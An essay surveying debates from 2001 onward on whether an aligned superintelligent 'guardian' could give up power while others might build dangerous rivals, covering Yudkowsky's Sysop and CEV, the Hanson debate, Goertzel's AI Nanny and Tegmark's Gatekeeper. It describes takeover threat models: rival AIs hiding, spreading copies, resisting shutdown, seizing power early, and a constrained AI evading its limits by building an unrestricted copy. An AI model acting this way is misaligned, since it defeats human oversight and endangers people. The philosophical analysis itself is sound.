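# Can an aligned superintelligence step back while others could still build a dangerous one?

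## What stepping back means, and why rivals make it hard

Since the early 2000s, philosophers and AI researchers have debated what an AI system with good aims should do once it is stronger than any government. Most people would presumably want it to let them run their own affairs, and a system that shared their aims might agree. But a company, a state or a small group might later build a system with much worse aims, when nobody is strong enough to stop it. If the first system stays strong enough to prevent this, it may have to stay that way permanently.

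A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field that matters for power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

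In recent American documents, "superintelligence" may simply mean artificial intelligence. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order takes its definition from an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so it would include a spam filter. The debate about stepping back concerns only the older, much narrower sense of the word.

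An aligned superintelligence acts on aims that its makers, or humanity at large, would endorse. Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good results, but Rendall and colleagues point out that this leaves it largely unknown why a system behaves as it does. Many different aims can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. A misaligned system could do enormous harm without malice, simply by using up resources that people need.

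A rival is a second superintelligence, built by someone else, that could do catastrophic harm or seize control. Some rivals would be misaligned, while others would be perfectly obedient to the wrong person. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, focuses on obedient systems. It raises the question of how long many people could command self-improving AI systems before one of those people ordered a system to hide, grow stronger and take over.

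A guardian is an AI system that keeps enough power to stop anyone from building a rival, or to stop a rival from succeeding. The idea is close to an older and broader one, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code could be one, if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another.

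A singleton can exist without any AI, and a guardian may have no interest in taxes or borders. Both ideas involve the ability to defeat every challenger. A guardian that can stop any rival superintelligence can very probably stop any army or parliament too, which would make it a singleton even if it never behaved like a ruler.

Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton of some kind eventually, and that a good one could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that separate powers cannot. The main danger is that everything depends on one power. When a single state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and the example of better-run societies may inspire reform. A singleton has no neighbours, so these remedies would be missing if it went bad. It might also last for ever, if surveillance and other security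 technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. These are reasons to want even a well-behaved guardian to leave at some point.

### Three degrees of stepping back

Stepping back means giving up control, and a guardian could do that to three degrees. It could keep its power without using it, hand the power to people or another system, or shut down.

Suppose an aligned superintelligence acts as guardian for some years and then steps back. Ten years later, forty engineers in a rented warehouse start a project that will produce a misaligned superintelligence unless someone intervenes. They mean no harm, but they wrongly believe their safety work is good enough.

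If the guardian has merely stopped using its power, it still has its computers, sensors and ability to act. It notices the warehouse within days and disables the machines. People are as safe as they were before it withdrew, but it can still overrule them at any moment, and they have only its restraint to rely on for keeping its interventions to rivals. Bostrom described an arrangement much like this, in which a superintelligent singleton acts as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. He also warned against assuming that any singleton must share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as expanding their own powers.

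If the guardian handed its power to an international agency, along with the monitoring network and the means to act on its findings, what happens at the warehouse depends on what the agency has done in the ten years since. The agency may have let the network decay because nothing ever happened, or its members may be unable to agree to send anyone in. Someone may even have taken control of the agency and be using the network against political opponents. If the guardian instead handed its power to another AI system, people would avoid these human failings, but their safety would depend on that system's alignment.

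If the guardian has shut down, the only monitoring left is whatever people have built themselves. The police may find the warehouse in time. If they don't, the engineers finish, and nothing on Earth can match what they built. People could have kept a copy of the guardian in a vault for emergencies, but whoever holds the key would hold the guardian's power, so keeping a copy is a way of handing that power over. The degrees of stepping back also differ in how easily anyone can reverse them, and a guardian that has only gone quiet can be back the same afternoon.

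### The argument from rivals

The warehouse case is an instance of a general argument:

1. Others will be able to build a dangerous superintelligence.
2. Only power comparable to a superintelligence's can reliably stop them.
3. Whoever keeps that power has not stepped back.

An aligned superintelligence must therefore either stay in charge or leave people exposed to rivals. Handing over its power would let the original system step back, but the recipient would then face the same choice.

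The claim that others will be able to build a dangerous superintelligence rests mostly on how knowledge and hardware spread. By one count, there were 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, and Rendall and colleagues note that several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Treaties could slow such programmes down. In the long run, though, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspectors will then have no short list of giant data centres to visit. The outcome may also depend on the least cautious developer, because if ninety-nine out of a hundred capable groups judge it too risky to go ahead, the remaining group can still do so and expose everyone to the risk.

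The risk from rivals accumulates over time. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, supposes that each AI project carries some risk of existential catastrophe through a sudden leap in ability. Humanity's chance of survival then shrinks exponentially until something ends the period of risk. In the simplest case, every project carries the same independent risk r, and the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − r)ⁿ. With an illustrative risk of 1 per cent per project, the chance of survival is about 37 per cent after a hundred projects and below 1 per cent after five hundred. On this arithmetic, a guardian that stops one rival and then leaves barely improves humanity's chance of survival. It would have to end the series of risky projects or make each later project much safer than the last.

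One reason it might take something like a superintelligence to stop rivals is that a rival superintelligence, once built, could resist being switched off. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, break into critical systems or talk people into leaving it running. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. That seems to leave ordinary institutions a chance to find dangerous projects and close them early. Some misaligned systems might make this easier by revealing themselves too soon. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that a system that expects its developers to shut it down or delete it may gamble on a takeover while it is still no stronger than its human opponents, because a small chance of success is better than certain defeat.

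The premise still holds because it includes the word "reliably". A defence that catches hasty or careless rivals will still miss a patient one, and missing one may be enough to cause disaster. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an AI system with capable robots could set up self-replicating factories and use them to improve its own intelligence until it found an attack that worked. If ordinary hiding places were too exposed, it could build underground or far from Earth. Finding every such project would require surveillance and analysis about as advanced as the AI being sought.

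The remaining premise is that whoever keeps the power has not stepped back. It concerns what stepping back means, and it rules out the mildest of the three degrees. On this view, a retired guardian is still a ruler, even if it gives no orders. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call living under such a ruler "domination", which means being subject to someone's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

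Anyone who thinks the dilemma can be solved has to reject one of these claims or find a way to make it false. Supporters of treaties mostly reject the claim that others will be able to build a dangerous superintelligence, because they expect states to keep control of the chips and laboratories. Supporters of better defences accept that rivals will appear but deny that only comparable power can stop them. They hope that secure software, protected infrastructure and many weaker AI systems working together will be enough. The two groups overlap, since a treaty needs enforcers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* ends with the hope that governments will use their own AI systems to enforce a worldwide moratorium, which would give those governments a great deal of power.

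Other writers propose a pivotal act, a single intervention that greatly and lastingly improves the odds that superintelligence arrives safely. They grant that others could currently build a rival, and want an aligned system to change that and then shut down. Advocates of a narrow guardian, a system that does only one thing, think it can keep power and still count as having stepped back. The best-known example is the "Gatekeeper" in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a superintelligence that interferes as little as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another.

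Another, less common reply comes from economics and questions how dangerous a rival would be. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) accepts that an advanced superintelligence would probably be misaligned and that people could do little to protect themselves by force, but denies that this guarantees catastrophe. It looks for the conditions under which humanity would survive. In one case, a superintelligence is too strong for people to punish but must still compete with other superintelligences for what people produce. If that competition protected people, adding a second superintelligence could make them safer.

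### Two assumptions behind the argument

The argument assumes that the first superintelligence is aligned. If it isn't, there is no guardian to step back. But "aligned" can mean aligned with the system's makers or with humanity, and their aims can differ. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first very capable systems will take orders from the people who run them. Obedience is probably easier to build than good values, it lets developers correct their mistakes, and people in charge of AI projects tend to like power. If the system is obedient, its owners decide whether it steps back.

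Owners may have little reason to make that decision. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a promise between the United States and China that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could sensibly sign beforehand, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. But once one of them has won, it gains nothing by sharing. A system aligned with humanity as a whole would not reason this way. The dilemma is clearest for such a system, which would gladly step back and stays only because of the danger to the people it would leave behind. It must also stay aligned for as long as it remains. Rendall and colleagues doubt that initial success guarantees this, particularly if the system has to compete with powerful misaligned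 ones.

The argument also assumes that the first system is far enough ahead, for long enough, to stop the others if it chooses. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superior technology to keep others from catching up. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, a few months' head start could quickly become a very wide gap. But the lead could also be lost to spies, or to countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. And if progress is gradual, the first system will have no miraculous weapons. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that it would fall back on hacking other projects' software, followed by elaborate monitoring, and warns that the attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war.

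One reader of that post noticed that the lead and the danger from rivals depend on the same facts. If whoever attacks first wins, an aligned system that moves first can stop everyone else. If the first system is too weak to do that, a hostile system that attacks first cannot keep what it wins either, because somebody will build a new system that displaces it. Another commenter agreed, and added that an act can succeed and still be very hard to carry out.

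## 2001 to 2008: a superintelligence meant to disappear when no longer needed

An early version of the argument from rivals supported a guardian that would stay. Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long study of how to design AI systems with good aims, published by the non-profit Singularity Institute. He imagined a superintelligence called the Sysop, short for "system operator", that would work like an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. People could ask it for nearly anything, including an upgrade to superintelligence. It would refuse to kill someone, to give anyone more than a fair share of resources, or to upload people (move their minds into a computer) against their will. His glossary calls it a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

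Yudkowsky explained the need for it through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in separate, peaceful communities called polises. He doubted the peace would last. If everyone who could build a superintelligence founded a polis with it, most founders might be decent, but sooner or later one would create an aggressor, which would conquer everybody not already protected by another superintelligence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If the polises' defences were perfect, a ruling class could instead create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could stop it. A single system underneath all the communities could prevent both the conquest and the torture.

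He expected the Sysop to remain but be easy to forget, which is the mildest degree of stepping back. People who hated interference could do as they liked with their own matter, but a command to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house would fail. Even if Earth became a reserve for people who wanted ordinary human lives, he thought the Sysop would keep an unobtrusive presence there, so that nobody could build a mind on a home computer and torment it.

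Yudkowsky thought that the system itself, rather than its programmers, should work out whether a Sysop was a good idea, using its basic values and facts that nobody yet knew. His reason for wanting a Sysop would disappear if someone showed that the aggressor and the torture chamber were not real dangers, or that a Sysop would not help. He did not present this as an exit condition, but it implies a demanding one, under which a Sysop could leave once nobody anywhere could create a successful aggressor or a sealed world of victims.

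### What humanity would want

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to put such questions to humanity as a whole. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called this second sense Fred's "volition".

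Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to everyone alive. An AI system would model people's minds and estimate how their wishes would change under four conditions. They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, and so finish reasoning through arguments they now abandon. They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, his extrapolated wishes would not include killing Steve. People would also have "grown up farther together", influencing one another as they do in life instead of reflecting alone.

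The system would then look for wishes that agree, taking into account how strong and clear they are. A weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer everyone into one. Where it could not predict people's later choices, it should keep their options open and wait.

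### Why the first version only asks a question

Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what people would want next. He thought the programmers of the first superintelligence would be ordinary people with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. Any list of moral principles they wrote would contain mistakes, and the system might enforce those mistakes for ever. He asked himself what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them to distrust their present selves and extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, so he tried to follow the same advice.

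The initial dynamic would work out what code extrapolated humanity would want to run, then rewrite or replace itself to match. The result might be a better method of extrapolation, another superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or something other than AI.

Yudkowsky tried hard to keep irreversible steps out of the starting procedure. He rejected a system that served each person's volition separately because it would have no way to change the rules between people, whereas a collective system could later turn into an individual one. He also revised his plan two days after drafting it. The original rules made every change a compromise between competing wishes, and he came to fear that nobody could get rid of the compromise. He now thought a strong enough agreement might need the power to rewrite the starting procedure entirely.

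He imagined a good result as a small set of background rules that people would experience as they now experience nature. Ageing is a background rule of the present world, and he wanted to replace it. He thought people should be able to learn all the new rules in a reasonable time, predict their effects and then run their own lives. But he left these rules out of the first version because they were guesses, added complexity and might be hard to remove once built in.

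Yudkowsky also did not expect people to live under CEV forever. Samantha Atkins, one of his correspondents, asked why humanity should accept a fix from outside instead of improving itself. He replied that the best arrangement he could imagine was temporary, "a breathing space to grow up". He guessed that people would want the system to provide "emergency first aid" but not to decide their future. As they became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their extrapolated ones, until a direct vote could settle matters. He saw no need to program this change separately, because a person's present decision already counts in the extrapolation and is outweighed mainly when a wiser version of that person would regret it.

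A move to direct voting would transfer the system's power to the voters, not remove it. They would control a system that could still overrule any individual, and they could use it to stop rivals.

### Off switches and steering wheels

Yudkowsky wrote that the system, while young, should not guess when people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to give a clear answer. It would instead call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. A working system would also shut down if extrapolated humanity did not want its extrapolated wishes carried out, unless people wanted something else in its place. In his phrase, it "vanishes in a puff of smoke". He considered this shutdown condition part of the basic design, since a system that does what people would want must stop if they would want it to stop.

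The programmers could stop the system too, up to a point. They could halt the work, vote to dissolve the system, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. They could not adjust a running system until it produced a future they liked, because that would amount to taking over the world. Yudkowsky put the rule this way: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Eventually the programmers would make a last decision, set the system irrevocably in motion and have no further special role.

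Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference website for AI alignment, adds a second check. The system would also extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and use them to approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole, but not to edit it. After a rejection, it would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would show no concern for others if given unchecked power. If that also failed, it would shut down safely.

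These shutdowns keep a faulty superintelligence from staying in charge, but they do nothing about rival projects. Yudkowsky wrote that until the team's last decision, anyone could say no and leave humanity no worse off than before. By his own account, though, humanity was already in danger, because careless AI projects were plentiful and faster computers kept making it easier for one of them to destroy the world by accident. A team that used its off switch would return everyone to that situation with less time left.

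### A superintelligence that fades and then vanishes

The best-known description of a superintelligence that leaves when no longer needed comes from December 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, online. They disagreed mainly about whether one small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). On 9 December, Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's vision as a team of geniuses making "a God to rule us all".

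Yudkowsky answered two days later in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He described himself as strongly individualistic and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and tried to act on his behalf. The good superintelligence he imagined would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanish when nobody needed it. He did not think such a system should be called a god, unless the fact that people now age and die is also called a malevolent god.

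Yet Yudkowsky thought he must not program this outcome in. He argued in the same post that builders with good intentions do not impose their personal values on the system, and his love of independence was one of those values. Other people might want a guardian that stays, or one that does more for them. The vanishing superintelligence was therefore his guess about what humanity would want, and the design did not guarantee it. He had also treated the Sysop as a guess in 2001, though he guessed then that it would stay.

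### An act of war, or George Washington?

Hanson replied in the comments that a preference about procedures is still a preference. A man may love Suzy, or he may love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, but either way the love is his. Similarly, Hanson argued, an AI system that follows Yudkowsky's procedure for combining everyone's wishes still does what Yudkowsky wants. He allowed that Yudkowsky's might be a superior kind of love, but said many people would still see the attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as "an act of war against them".

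Yudkowsky answered that someone who offers to cut a pie into three fair shares is not morally equivalent to someone who takes the whole pie, even though both do what they want. He argued that equating them is like calling George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy. Yudkowsky objected on the same grounds to calling the choice not to control others a form of control.

This is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but Hanson had also predicted how others would react. A government that discovered the project would have little more than the team's word that the system would be fair and might one day leave. Hanson added that if the AI took two years to grow and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping such a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. Secrecy might protect the project but would also make it look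 more like preparation for war.

Yudkowsky had designed CEV partly to prevent such fights. He had argued in November that competing teams would find it easier to cooperate if they all backed a procedure that covers everyone than if one wanted libertarianism and another social democracy. A commenter on Arbital doubted that giving every living person equal weight would achieve this, because it would drastically cut the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to obstruct the project. The commenter suggested that the natural way to avoid conflict would be to give everybody enough influence that they gained nothing by breaking away.

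The comparison with Washington has problems too. Another reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* objected that Washington had fought a violent war of secession and later crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt by farmers. A more important difference for the question of stepping back is that Washington handed power to successors, and the United States kept its army and courts when he went home. A superintelligence that vanished would leave its successors without the power that had protected them, unless it had first given them something comparable.

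Hanson was less hostile to the plan than the phrase "act of war" suggests. In an exchange on 15 December, he approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans and objected only that people might overestimate the chance of needing them. When Yudkowsky asked what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson pictured a ring of power on a pedestal, with a dozen people standing around it. He would take the ring if someone else was about to grab it and he thought he would use it better, and he would accept that the others might regard this as an act of war and kill him first. Then he would think very carefully and look for advice.

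### Would an extrapolated humanity choose shutdown?

Yudkowsky left this question open. He discouraged speculation about what CEV would choose, and announced that 48 hours of arguing about it on a mailing list would cost $10. But his design has some fairly clear implications.

CEV was meant to act on what people would want if they knew more, including about rival superintelligences. Hardly anyone wants to be killed by a misaligned superintelligence, and Arbital uses this as its model case of agreement. People would agree that they don't want to be eaten by a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that turns everything into paperclips, even if they never agreed on pizza toppings. CEV was also supposed to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer the future in a particular direction, so blocking rivals would probably be among the first things it did.

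Extrapolated humanity would also have a reason to put off shutdown. Keeping the guardian for another year leaves shutdown possible, but a guardian that has shut down cannot come back after a rival has won. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's dislike of irreversible steps will therefore tend to wait. The same reasoning will apply the next year, so shutdown could be put off indefinitely unless the danger shrinks or the drawbacks of staying grow.

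People might still choose shutdown if rivals could no longer win, if a successor had taken over the job of stopping them, or if people valued independence enough to accept the danger. If humanity were split over whether independence was worth the danger, the result could depend on which option was the default. Yudkowsky wanted blocking an agreement to be easier than forming one. A determined minority could therefore end the guarding if continuing it required agreement, while a frightened minority could keep the guardian in place if shutting it down required agreement. It is unclear from his rules which would require agreement.

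A minority can cause worse trouble, depending on how the system combines people's wishes. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to a possible bargaining method that would give each person an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations failed. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For an ordinary person, failed negotiations are then worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. The 1 per cent could demand the entire future in return for doing no harm, and the others would have reason to accept. Yudkowsky rejected that fallback for this reason, and added that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway.

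Growing up may not solve the problem of rivals either. Direct voting becomes sensible once most people are wise enough to decide well, but one reckless person could still build a rival. If growing up includes becoming superintelligent, as he hoped, many more people will be able to build one.

### If the rules remain, has anything stepped back?

Unlike gravity, a background rule against hostile superintelligences needs an enforcer, because something has to find and stop each attempt to build one. That enforcer would be a guardian, even if people experienced the rule as a law of nature.

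The 2008 picture therefore includes both the mildest degree of stepping back, in which the superintelligence fades into the background, and the most complete, in which it vanishes. Yudkowsky said it would leave once nobody needed it, but he did not say how the world would reach that point while rivals were still possible.

Elsewhere Yudkowsky seems to have expected some enforcement to last. In 2004 he guessed that the successor to CEV would contain a Bill of Rights, which might bind every later system for ever, even if people changed their minds. On 30 November 2008, less than two weeks before he described the vanishing superintelligence, he called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued in the debate with Hanson that many powers able to attack one another would spend huge resources on defence and deterrence. This reason for wanting a singleton would still apply after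 humanity had grown up.

The two positions are compatible if the superintelligence can disappear while a singleton remains. One of the singletons Yudkowsky mentioned in the same post was a galactic operating system that 80 per cent of the population could control by vote. In that case, the superintelligence would have stepped back by handing over its power, and people would depend on the voters instead.

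Yudkowsky could reply that under CEV nobody outside humanity is in charge, because the rules come from people's own extrapolated wishes. He valued the design partly for that reason. But living people might not recognise those wishes as theirs. Yudkowsky said CEV had no moral authority and thought people should feel free to disagree with it. He also thought the system should neither argue with them nor show them its reasoning, so that they would develop their own philosophies. Until direct voting began, they would have to live with its decisions without seeing the reasons.

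His later plan changed the order of events. According to Arbital, CEV is much too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, so a more limited system should first carry out a pivotal act that removes the immediate danger. CEV would be the next step for its builders to agree on. If the act permanently ended the threat from rivals, a later CEV system could consider shutting down without exposing anyone to that threat. If the act only delayed the threat, the CEV system would have to take over as guardian and use its own extrapolation to determine when it was no longer needed. Other writers later tried to avoid such an open-ended judgement by giving the guardian a fixed term.

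## 2011 to 2019: guardians with a fixed term or a single duty

The best-known guardian with an end date is the "AI Nanny". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was himself trying to build artificial general intelligence, proposed it in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wanted an AI system to watch over humanity for a limited time, as a nanny watches over children until they grow up. It would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, futurists' name for a time when machines smarter than people transform the world faster than anyone can follow.

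Yudkowsky had also hoped for a breathing space in which to grow up, but Goertzel thought his plans would take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. A less ambitious machine might come first. Goertzel gave five premises for building one:

1. Nobody can practically halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
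3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long limit on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel extended the argument about rivals to cover synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. He called his own solution odious, but he said the same of government, which he also thought people needed.

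Only the last premise gives the nanny a reason to leave, and Goertzel did not always require it. In the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the nanny could delay the Singularity or prevent it forever. LessWrong's short reference entry *Nanny AI* lists another possibility, a delay that ends when the world meets conditions set in advance.

### What the nanny would do

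Goertzel described the nanny as only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. That is a much smaller gap than the one between people and frogs, but apes have no say in what people do with their forests, so the nanny would still be strong enough to act as a guardian. It would be connected to surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would also control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes. Its choices would follow from a list of built-in goals:

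- not to change those goals;
- not to change its own intelligence rapidly;
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- to avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
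- to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it is misreading its goals.

Goertzel offered this as a rough sketch and admitted that 200 years was a somewhat arbitrary number.

The AI Nanny would end its term by passing control to a more intelligent AI, unlike a human nanny, who leaves grown children to run their own lives. It is therefore the first in a succession of guardians. People would use its term to work out what the next one should be like, and they would not necessarily govern themselves afterwards.

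Some of the goals also conflict. The successor must be more intelligent than the nanny, so it is the kind of technology the nanny has to prevent. The nanny would need to let one project build a superintelligence while suppressing all the others. Goertzel did not say who would choose that project, or what should happen if a strong majority of people opposed the handover when the deadline arrived.

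### The objections Goertzel answered

When critics said that setting up a nanny would require a world government, Goertzel replied that it would, "sort of". Either one party would install the nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they do today. He expected such cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the risks.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, thought a world government was unlikely to appear peacefully under existing conditions. They could imagine countries giving up their sovereignty after a disaster, such as a computer virus that used some AI and wrecked infrastructure, or a self-improving AI that failed spectacularly. They thought installing a guardian without permission was worse, because a state that learned of an AI built to take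 control might respond with a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Hanson's remark about an act of war therefore applies to the nanny too. Goertzel was right that both routes are conceivable, but he did not show how anyone could take either safely.

He also responded to the suspicion that the builders would secretly program the nanny to obey them. His main reply was that other people might suspect this too, and would capture and torture the builders to get the password. That threat would deter the builders only until they switched the nanny on, since a nanny that obeyed them would also protect them. He also suggested developing the nanny through an open, international and democratic process. This is more convincing, but it requires governments to cooperate in a way they do not yet.

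Goertzel acknowledged that nobody could specify the nanny's goals precisely, and called this a tough problem. He relied on the nanny being open to the possibility that it was misreading its goals, but conceded that it might misread that instruction too. He answered only "Oops" when another critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

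Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of Yudkowsky's institute, used this difficulty to dispute the premise that a nanny is much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. According to LessWrong, they argued that a safe nanny would require solving most of the same problems. Goertzel answered part of this argument by pointing out that a superintelligence that repeatedly rewrites itself must keep its goals intact through every change, while a nanny avoids that problem by staying much as it is. But the nanny's makers would still have to choose the right goals to begin with.

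In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) concluded that the nanny had promise but might not work. Its goals would have to be precise enough for it to stop other systems from taking control without harming human interests, and it was unclear how much easier they would be to define than those of a less restricted system. Goertzel had designed the nanny to prevent other people from building unsafe systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy left it out of the proposals they recommended most, but admitted that several of those, such as confining an AI or letting it only answer questions, would not prevent this.

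Other critics expected the nanny to become a dictator. Goertzel answered that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. This is a good reply if the system's goals are written into it explicitly. Goertzel expected systems of that kind to reach general intelligence first, and accepted that an AI copied closely from the human brain might be harder to turn into a nanny. Developers have since built their most capable systems by training neural networks, which contain no list of goals to write or check, so his answer does not apply to them.

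The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a different reason to expect trouble, arguing that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and protect itself. Goertzel thought this applied to systems competing with others of similar strength, while the nanny would have no equals. His answer fails because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy explain, the argument does not depend on competition. Extra resources help with nearly any goal, and a system that no longer exists cannot pursue one. Goertzel also wanted the nanny's goals to include remaining stronger than any human for 200 years. It would hold on to power because its makers had told it to, and people would have to trust it to give that power up on time.

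When critics asked what would happen after 200 years, Goertzel wrote that he had "no effing idea", and that this was the point. By then, two centuries of protected research would have shown what was possible. If somebody solved the hard problems after 20 years, people could wait out the other 180 in safety and comfort. If nobody had by the deadline, they could relaunch the nanny for a couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control.

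The advice to be patient is reasonable if the nanny is working well, but renewing its term is harder. The nanny has to hand over to a more intelligent AI by the deadline, even if nobody knows how to make one safe, and it strongly resists changes to its goals. It might therefore put an unsafe system in charge before anyone could start a second term. If people did find a way to renew the term, they could put off the handover indefinitely, just as they could put off shutdown under CEV.

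### Staying ahead without growing quickly

Goertzel forbade the nanny to improve itself rapidly, partly because a system that makes itself far more intelligent may lose its original aims. But a hidden rival without that restriction could overtake the nanny, so the nanny would have to catch every such project before rapid self-improvement began. Goertzel was confident that it could. He compared the nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

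But humans would have 200 years to do research. If the AI nanny let their computers and other tools improve, its lead over them would shrink. If it held their technology back to preserve its lead, they would learn less about building a good successor, which is the purpose of the delay.

The rule against *rapid* change leaves room for slow improvement. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that Goertzel and a co-author later suggested an AI could consult people and other AI systems at length while improving itself, to avoid unwanted changes. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that such limits would always hold, because a system might treat them as obstacles to its goals. It might get around a reluctance to improve quickly by building a copy of itself without that reluctance. The nanny would have a particular reason to try this, because the limit makes it worse at stopping rivals.

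The nanny would also need to be built first. One reader of Goertzel's essay predicted that several human-level systems would appear at about the same time, some of them warlike, and that the nanny might not be the strongest. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel later acknowledged that it might be easier to create a dramatically self-improving AI than a constrained nanny. If so, careless developers would have an easier route to power than careful ones.

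### A gatekeeper with one goal

Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, described a Gatekeeper whose only duty is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence, interfering as little as necessary. It would be free to improve itself, so it would not have the nanny's difficulty in staying ahead. But its makers would have to ensure that its goal survived every improvement, which is the problem Goertzel wanted to avoid.

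The Gatekeeper would leave people in charge of everything else. Tegmark imagined it protecting an egalitarian society in which robots do nearly all the work and everyone has a comfortable income. In Conn's summary, these robots are slightly less intelligent than people.

It might begin by spreading ideas in favor of human self-determination and against superintelligence. If some researchers went ahead anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them and finally sabotage their work. Tegmark suggested that it could use nanotechnology to erase their progress from their computers and brains, and that the sabotage might go almost unnoticed.

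That example shows how much depends on what "as little as necessary" means. Secretly editing a scientist's memory disrupts society less than a public ban enforced by inspectors. Many people would still prefer the ban, because they would know about it and could argue against it. A gatekeeper that minimises disruption could therefore do things that would outrage people if they found out.

The Gatekeeper also has to watch far more people than it will ever stop. To find a project in time, it needs to know what everyone capable of starting one is doing. Once ordinary computers are enough for such a project, that means almost everybody. Tegmark wanted it to use the least intrusive surveillance possible, but even the minimum that works may be extensive.

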